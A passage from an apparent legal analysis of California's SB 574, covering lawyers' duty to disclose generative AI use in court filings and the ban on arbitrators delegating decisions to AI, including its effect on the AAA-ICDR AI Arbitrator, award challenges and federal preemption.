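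By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French, in a year when it expected about 24,000 cases. Schmitz reports that Justice Diner said the court knew people had used AI in more than two of them. If AI had generated content in just 1% of those cases, the court should have received declarations in about 240.

The total had reached only four or five by the following spring, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). The court expected about 35,000 new files in 2025, and more than half the people at a recent immigration meeting had indicated by a show of hands that they used AI. Some of them may have used it only in ways that need no declaration, such as checking grammar, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from the show of hands. But exempt uses are unlikely to explain such a large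 gap between reported use and declarations.

Unclear instructions don't fully explain it either. Lawyers still asked the court to clarify when they had to declare AI use, but the court had told them where to put the declaration, posted videos with examples, and promised that judges would not draw a negative inference from a declaration alone. California lawyers won't have any of these at the start.

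Weak enforcement is a more likely cause. The court first ordered a lawyer to personally pay costs for undisclosed AI use in June 2025, setting the amount at $100, after two fake citations revealed what he had done. That October, Chief Justice Paul Crampton still found it "disconcerting" that so few lawyers were disclosing AI use. He threatened higher costs and contempt proceedings, according to Schmitz (2025) in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. All the published counts predate that warning, so they don't show how lawyers respond when the penalty is serious.

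SB 574 will probably lead to a higher disclosure rate than two in 24,000, because it is a statute, a breach can put a lawyer's license at risk, and law firms have been publicizing it for months. Firms can also add a standard sentence to their templates, which would produce high formal compliance but tell judges little about any particular brief.

### What other courts ask for

US courts have disagreed about disclosure since *Mata*. In May 2023, while that case was still pending, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court in Dallas began requiring every lawyer to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, proposed a similar certificate for briefs but dropped it in June 2024 after public comments. It reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for what they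 filed.

Florida's 2026 rule focuses on accuracy rather than disclosure. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed disclosure as a penalty on a firm that had misled the court. The order requires more detail than SB 574 does, but it applies only to that firm.

In a 2026 interim report, England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed different rules for different types of document. It saw no need for a general duty to disclose AI use where a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for the document. For trial witness statements, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content, because a statement should contain the witness's own evidence.

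| Approach | What the lawyer must state | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 574 | That the lawyer used generative AI | Each court document prepared with it |
| Federal Court of Canada | That AI created content, and in which paragraphs | Each litigation document containing such content |
| Judge Starr's 2023 order | That AI will not draft filings, or that a person will check what it drafts | Once in each case |
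| Florida's 2026 rule | That the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Each signed filing |
| England's interim proposal | That AI did not generate the witness's evidence | Trial witness statements |

The English approach seems better matched to the risk than SB 574, which requires the same disclosure for legal arguments and witnesses' accounts. A judge can check a legal argument against published cases, whoever wrote it, but cannot easily tell whether software has reworded a witness's account.

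### Whether disclosure is worth requiring

The best argument for disclosure is that it alerts opposing counsel to check the citations. Chief Justice Crampton said in National Magazine's *If you’re going to be using AI, we want to know* that opponents may then examine each citation much more carefully, instead of assuming that a case exists because a lawyer cited it. Justice Diner hoped that opposing counsel would do most of the checking. In *Noland* and *Lnu*, the opposing lawyers failed to alert the court to the fabrications. A disclosure might have prompted them to search for the cases, although the filing lawyers in *Lnu* later denied using AI and might not have disclosed it.

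Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, objected to the Federal Court's notice the day it came out, calling the requirement "overly broad" and warning that it could impede the use of innovative legal tools (Sookman, 2023). In later explanations, the court exempted grammar checkers and research software, which answered part of his objection. The objection is stronger against SB 574, because the Canadian notice covers only content that AI created or generated, while California's duty covers "use" and has no exemptions.

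Stigma is harder to deal with. The Canadian court promised not to hold a declaration against anyone, but Crampton's argument depends on readers being more suspicious of a declared brief. A lawyer who discloses can expect closer checking, and a client who sees the disclosure may question the bill. A competitor who uses AI without disclosing it avoids both. Consistent enforcement would reduce that advantage, but it is difficult because undisclosed use is hard to detect.

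If nearly everyone discloses, a disclosure does little to help an opponent find false citations. Suppose that ten of 1,000 motions contain a false citation and that AI helped with all ten. If 100 of the 1,000 motions carry a disclosure, an opponent who checks one of those has a one in ten chance of finding a false citation. If 900 carry one, the chance falls to one in 90, compared with one in 100 for a motion picked at random. The broad reading makes such widespread disclosure likely. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the July hearing that the practitioners she had spoken with treat AI output as a first draft that they must review, which suggests that AI drafting is already routine for some lawyers.

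Another objection is that disclosure adds little once lawyers must verify their citations. Wayne Stacy, quoted by Holland & Hart, called SB 574 largely "duplicative" of older ethics rules, and a similar complaint applies to overlap within the statute. If a responsible lawyer has personally verified every case, the judge has less reason to care how the lawyer found it. This argument is persuasive for legal citations if lawyers actually do the checking, but less so for summaries of evidence and translations, which the citation rule may not cover. Crampton gave both invented evidence and inaccurate translations as reasons for Canada's declaration.

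A more specific disclosure would meet several of these objections. The Judicial Council could create a short form with separate boxes for AI research, drafting, editing and translation. Opposing parties would learn which parts of a document to check first, and lawyers would not have to reveal their prompts.

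## From January 2027: what arbitrators may not do

Section 1282.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on information it generated "outside the record" unless they first make "appropriate disclosures" to the parties and, as far as practical, let the parties comment. Arbitrators have no general duty to tell the parties about AI use, whereas lawyers must tell the court about AI use in any document, however small.

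Both prohibitions closely follow guidelines that the Silicon Valley arbitration center SVAMC published in 2024. The January version of § 1282.1, which Puri (2026) prints in full in *AI in ADR*, also borrowed from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline, including a sentence that made arbitrators responsible for all aspects of an award. Vague wording is acceptable in professional guidelines because arbitrators can use their own judgment in following them. But a court applying § 1282.1 may have to decide whether an award stands, and WilmerHale points out that the Legislature did not define the decision-making process or the tasks that count as delegation.

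### What the dropped clauses imply

One of the four clauses that the Legislature removed in August would have barred AI from replacing an arbitrator's "independent analysis of the facts, the law, and the evidence". Even without that clause, an arbitrator who lets software weigh the evidence and adopts the result has delegated part of the decision in any ordinary sense. An arbitrator accused of relying on an AI analysis could argue that the Legislature considered requiring independent analysis and decided against it. That argument is weak because the Assembly privacy committee had already described most of the clauses as restating the ban on delegation, and removing a restatement leaves the ban in place.

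By contrast, Farella Braun + Martel described the clause on tasks that "could influence" a decision as separating support tasks from anything that might sway the outcome, and almost any useful help might do that. Without the clause, the more natural reading is that AI may influence a decision as long as the arbitrator makes it. Senator Umberg's statement in the Daily Journal that a human must "make ultimate decisions" supports that reading. But the words "any part" mean that the arbitrator must do more than sign the final decision.

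The Legislature also dropped the sentence on responsibility for the award, but arbitrators still cannot shift that responsibility to the software. They sign the award, and § 1282.1 preserves their duties of competence and diligence.

A workable test would be whether the arbitrator personally answered each question on which the award depends, such as which witness to believe, what the contract means and how much one side owes. Mondaq's *The End Of "My AI Made Me Do It"* proposes a similar test of whether the tool supports adjudication "or begins to perform it".

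### Five tasks for an arbitrator

Suppose a roofing contractor claims $180,000 for a delay it blames on the building's owner, and the arbitrator wants AI to help with the case.

A chronology of the parties' emails is the safest use of generative AI because each entry refers to a dated document that the arbitrator can open. The main danger is omission. If the chronology leaves out the email in which the contractor agreed to start late, an arbitrator who reads nothing else has let the software exclude that email from consideration.

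A summary of testimony is riskier because the software selects what to keep and how to phrase it. The summary may omit a witness's hesitation or a concession made halfway through a long answer. An arbitrator who heard the witnesses can use it as a reminder and check the passages that matter, but one who reads only the summary has left much of the weighing of evidence to the software. Relying on the summary alone is tempting, since the 2,000-page transcript in *LaPaglia* would take about 67 hours to read at two minutes a page.

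The second prohibition can also apply to legal research. Puri thinks the bill's disclosure rule was aimed at arbitrators who use AI for research. If an AI tool finds a real decision and the arbitrator reads it, there is arguably nothing to disclose, because the arbitrator is relying on what a court wrote. But if the arbitrator relies on an AI memo on how California courts treat delay claims, the memo is AI-generated information that neither party supplied. The arbitrator should send it to both sides and give them a few days to respond. That would probably have exposed the five invented authorities in *ARIHQ* before the award, because the parties could have looked them up.

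The rule also covers facts, so an arbitrator who asks a chatbot what roofers usually charge per day and uses the answer to calculate damages must tell the parties first. WilmerHale notes that the Legislature did not specify what an appropriate disclosure contains or when comment is impractical. At a minimum, the parties would need to see the information, because they cannot correct a figure if they know only that the arbitrator used ChatGPT.

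Using AI to draft the reasons for an award comes close to what the law forbids. Suppose the arbitrator has decided that the owner caused 20 of the 30 days of delay, lists the grounds, and asks AI to turn them into prose. The software is then only writing up a decision the arbitrator has already made. The judge in *ARIHQ* thought that writing reasons helps an arbitrator test a first impression, and a California court could accept that view. But California law does not generally require arbitrators to give reasons, which makes it harder to argue that writing them is always part of deciding. An arbitrator who asks AI to supply the grounds does break the rule, because the software then decides why one side wins.

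An arbitrator most clearly breaches the law by asking the software for a proposed outcome before forming a view and then adopting it. An arbitrator who decides first and then asks the software to find weaknesses in the decision is less likely to breach the law. The answer might change the arbitrator's mind, but so might a colleague's criticism, and the Legislature removed the clause that would have banned this kind of influence.

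### The AI Arbitrator under the new rule

The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator performs most of these tasks in a single case, and a human arbitrator reviews the result. In April 2026 Puri wrote that the bill would make the service "virtually unusable", and Reed Smith concluded that California-based arbitrations could not use it. Both were discussing an earlier, longer version of the bill, but the later version kept the ban on delegating any part of the decision.

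| Step | Likely position under § 1282.1 |
|---|---|
| AI selects the human arbitrator | Outside the ban, because choosing an arbitrator is not part of that arbitrator's decision |
| AI summarizes each side's filings, and the parties correct the summaries | Probably allowed if the human also reads the important documents |
| AI identifies the key issues and builds a timeline, and the parties comment | Uncertain, because the choice of issues can determine the result |
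| AI analyzes each issue, and the human gives feedback | Probably a breach unless the human analyzes the issue independently |
| AI drafts the award, including any damages and fees | Probably a breach unless the human has already decided who wins and how much |
| Human approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it | Required, but may come too late to cure the earlier steps |

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) best argument is that the human arbitrator has complete control. It says the software acts mainly as "an analytical and summarizing tool", and that an experienced arbitrator validates every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) explains that, before the draft exists, the arbitrator also reviews the case summaries with the parties' comments and confirms the structure for the AI's legal analysis. The AAA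 can argue that its arbitrators still make the decision, just as a judge does when editing a law clerk's draft.

The parties' consent supports a more technical argument that the human arbitrator has delegated nothing. Section 1282.1 forbids arbitrators to delegate "their" decision-making process. Under rule R-2(c), the parties agree to let the AI make a preliminary decision, so that task was arguably never the arbitrator's to delegate. But by the same argument, any institution could escape the ban by assigning decisions to software in its rules. The American Arbitration Association's rule R-7 also appoints the human to "hear and decide the case", which suggests that the whole decision belongs to the human from the start.

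The case against the service relies largely on the AAA's own descriptions. The rules call the AI's work a "preliminary decision", which is hard to distinguish from part of the decision-making process. In material quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AAA-ICDR promised that the AI would "evaluate the merits of claims". Mayer Brown (2025) quotes Ms. Gitman as saying that the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment". The comparison with a law clerk also has a limit, because § 1282.1 forbids delegation to software but not to clerks.

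The law's text seems to favor the argument against the service, at least when the human arbitrator starts from the AI's analysis. WilmerHale leaves open whether meaningful human review can cure earlier AI involvement. The $2,500 fee leaves little room for a full independent review. At $400 an hour, the whole fee would pay for only six and a quarter hours, and the AAA takes its administrative fee out of it.

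The second prohibition should cause less trouble. Rule R-6(c) limits the AI and the human to what the parties submitted, and Puri reports that the software does not consult the internet. But its developers trained it on past awards. If the software learned the typical cost of a delay from those awards and used that figure in its analysis, the figure would come from outside the record, and the parties never see the analysis.

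The AAA appears not to have said publicly since the bill's enactment whether it will keep offering the service in California. It could have the human arbitrator read the filings and record a tentative decision on each issue before seeing the AI's analysis. That would reduce the savings but make it much harder to prove that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. The AAA could also offer California parties its existing nonbinding option under rule R-13. The ban on delegation might still apply to the human arbitrator, but no court could enter the result as a judgment unless the parties agreed, so the losing party would have little reason to challenge it.

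### Whether the parties can waive the ban

Section 1282.1 contains no exception for consent. The sections on either side of it in the California Arbitration Act suggest that the omission matters, because § 1282 and § 1282.2 both begin by allowing the parties to agree otherwise.

Under California's Civil Code, people can waive a law that exists solely for their benefit, but a private agreement cannot override a law "established for a public reason". Two companies in a roofing dispute could argue that the ban protects only them, since nobody else is affected if software decides the case. The opposing argument is that the state has its own interest in who makes arbitration awards, because courts use public power to enforce them.

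*Azteca Construction v. ADR Consulting*, a 2004 California Court of Appeal decision, supports the stricter view. The parties had agreed to arbitrate under the AAA's construction rules, which let the AAA make the final decision on objections to an arbitrator. One side objected within the statutory deadline, but the AAA kept the arbitrator. The court vacated the award because the parties could not contract out of the Act's disqualification rules. A court could treat the ban on AI delegation as the same kind of basic safeguard, although *Azteca* concerned neutrality, where the risk to the public is more obvious.

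A party that knows about the arbitrator's use of AI but waits to see who wins before objecting might still lose the right to complain. Courts dislike tactical silence, and they could refuse relief on that ground without deciding whether an agreement made in advance is valid.

### Experiments on AI judges and human reviewers

The ban applies no matter how good the software is, but the ban's value depends partly on whether AI decides cases well and whether people catch its mistakes.

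In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of it, and changing the model's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, they gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

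Those results are impressive, but the cases came with settled facts and, in the second experiment, a legal answer that the researchers could score. Many arbitrations depend on whom to believe or how to divide blame, and those questions have no known correct answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models from 2024 on 500 questions drawn from real cases with competing legal arguments. The models sometimes chose one party and sometimes the other when asked the identical question repeatedly, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. Newer models may be steadier. If they are not, a human reviewing a single draft could not tell that a second run might have favored the other side.

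Evidence on human review comes mostly from outside arbitration. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on each of them by about 23 percentage points.

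Professionals do not always defer, however. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (Ben-Michael et al., 2025), giving a judge an algorithm's risk assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. But a risk score is easier to ignore than a complete draft award with reasons.

The doctors' results suggest that training alone does not make review reliable. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* observes that human oversight works only if arbitrators engage with the case itself, and asks how they can do so while still saving time. An arbitrator who writes down a tentative result before reading the draft would at least notice when the two differ.

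### Challenging an award

Section 1282.1 sets no fine or special procedure. Courts also generally protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their decisions, so a breach would likely lead to a petition to vacate the award. Mayer Brown advises that awards showing signs of improper delegation "may now face a challenge grounded in statute". The strength of that challenge depends on which arbitration law the court applies.

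| Ground | California, § 1286.2 | Federal, FAA § 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, fraud or undue means | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Corruption, or failure to disclose or step aside when the Act requires it | "Evident partiality" or corruption |
| Misconduct | By a neutral arbitrator, if it substantially prejudiced a party's rights | Refusing to hear evidence or other misbehavior that prejudiced a party |
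| Exceeding powers | Yes, if the court cannot correct the award without changing the merits | Yes |
| Breaking the state's arbitration act | Yes, if it substantially prejudiced a party's rights | Not a separate ground |

The last row is the most important because § 1286.2(a)(5) covers conduct by arbitrators "contrary to the provisions of this title", and the Legislature put § 1282.1 in that title. A party in state court therefore does not have to persuade a judge that AI delegation resembles an older form of misconduct. Before SB 574, LaPaglia's lawyer had to rely on a case about an impostor and an 1853 decision about accountants. The jurisdictional rule that ended LaPaglia's federal case also sends most small challenges to state court, where the new ground is available.

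The challenger must still show substantial prejudice. In disputes over excluded evidence, California courts ask whether the arbitrator might well have made a different award if the evidence had been admitted. That test is awkward to apply to AI use. If the software wrote a sound award for the owner in the roofing case, the contractor can only speculate that a human would have decided differently. A fabricated authority or an overlooked document would make prejudice much easier to show.

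A statute that forbids delegation arguably limits an arbitrator's powers, so a challenger could argue that the arbitrator exceeded them. That argument does not require showing prejudice. But courts normally treat an arbitrator's mistakes of law as final, and a judge may treat misuse of an AI tool as such a mistake. Under the FAA, the challenger has only the general grounds for vacating an award. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the New York lawyer Omer Er expected parties to argue that the AI's influence amounted to misconduct or improper delegation.

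Proof is the greater obstacle because California's Evidence Code generally prevents arbitrators from testifying in later civil cases about their decisions, so the challenger usually cannot ask how the arbitrator wrote the award. The deadlines are also short. If the arbitrator serves the award on March 1, 2027, a party has 100 days, until June 9, to petition a California court. The FAA allows only three months.

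In AI Arbitrator cases, everyone knows that AI drafted the award, so the dispute would be about how much the human did. The best evidence would be a comparison of the AI's draft with the final award. Under rule R-11, a party may request case documents, but the AAA decides whether they are privileged or confidential, so it could probably refuse to release the draft. A court might still infer delegation from a very short review or from an error that anyone reading the file would have noticed.

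### Whether federal law overrides the ban

The FAA applies to most commercial contracts and overrides state laws that stand in the way of arbitration agreements. In January 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff saw no conflict because the bill was "not affecting the arbitration of claims" and only provided guidelines for using AI. The staff spent about a page on preemption law and then dismissed the concern in one sentence, although Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reported that the analysis had "raised questions" about the arbitrator provisions.

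Their reasoning works for an arbitrator who secretly uses ChatGPT, because the parties agreed to a human decision and § 1282.1 helps them get one. It is weaker when both sides chose the AI Arbitrator, because the state would then be blocking the procedure in their contract. David Horton of the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks preemption. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, noted that the FAA requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.

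The US Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down California rules on arbitration. In *Preston v. Ferrer* (2008), it held that the state could not send a dispute to its Labor Commissioner first when the parties had agreed to arbitrate it. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), it rejected a California rule against many class action waivers because the rule interfered with "fundamental attributes of arbitration". The majority stressed that parties may design procedures for speed and low cost, which are the main selling points of the AI Arbitrator. The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), blocking a California law that penalized employers for requiring workers to sign arbitration agreements.

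Some precedents also support California. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court let a California court pause an arbitration because the parties had chosen California law, so § 1282.1 may apply when a contract adopts the California Arbitration Act. The California Supreme Court held in *Cable Connection v. DIRECTV* (2008) that the FAA does not limit state courts to the federal grounds for reviewing awards. In *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), it upheld a state deadline for paying arbitration fees, but only after interpreting the statute to excuse some late payments.

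A more basic argument is that the FAA does not protect decisions by software, because Congress passed it in 1925 with human arbitrators in mind. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held, as one ground for its decision, that the FAA did not protect a new form of mass arbitration because it was too unlike the arbitration Congress had envisioned. Schmitz likewise doubted that an award made by AI alone would be enforceable under the FAA. The AI Arbitrator keeps a human in the process, which makes it easier to call arbitration but also easier to reconcile with § 1282.1.

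A court could avoid the constitutional question by ruling that careful human review satisfies the ban. If it cannot, the ban is most likely to survive where an arbitrator delegated to AI without disclosing it, and least likely to survive where two businesses knowingly agreed to an AI-led process. A consumer contract with the process in the small print would be a harder case, because the same preemption rules generally protect those contracts too.

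Securities disputes may be exempt for a different reason. In *Credit Suisse First Boston v. Grunwald* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that federal securities law displaced California's ethics standards for arbitrators in cases run by the industry's self-regulatory body. The same reasoning could prevent § 1282.1 from applying in such cases.

### International cases and rules elsewhere

If a San Jose company arbitrates against a Taiwanese supplier in San Francisco, § 1282.1 probably does not apply, because § 1297.17 displaces that part of the Act in international commercial cases. The international title also requires that each party get a full opportunity to present its case. An arbitrator who relied on undisclosed AI research could violate that requirement, because the parties would have no chance to respond to the research. Without § 1282.1, it would be harder to challenge an arbitrator who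 delegated the decision to AI but used only the parties' materials.

Institutional guidance may cover some of that gap. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline tells arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers to AI and encourages them to consult the parties about using it, but it is binding only if the parties adopt it. According to WilmerHale, the AAA-ICDR's March 2025 guidance asks arbitrators to disclose generative AI use when it materially affects the process or their reasoning. That is broader than California's disclosure rule in one respect, because it can cover AI analysis of evidence already in the record.

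The European Union regulates the tools as well as the people who use them. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research facts and law and apply the law to the facts, or if they are intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. The preamble limits this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties, which would include a binding arbitration, and excludes purely administrative tasks. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI output. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

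In Europe, an AI Arbitrator that met those requirements could lawfully analyze a case and propose a result if a person made the final decision and the country's arbitration law allowed it. California imposes no design requirements on the software, but it may forbid a human arbitrator from using the same analysis.
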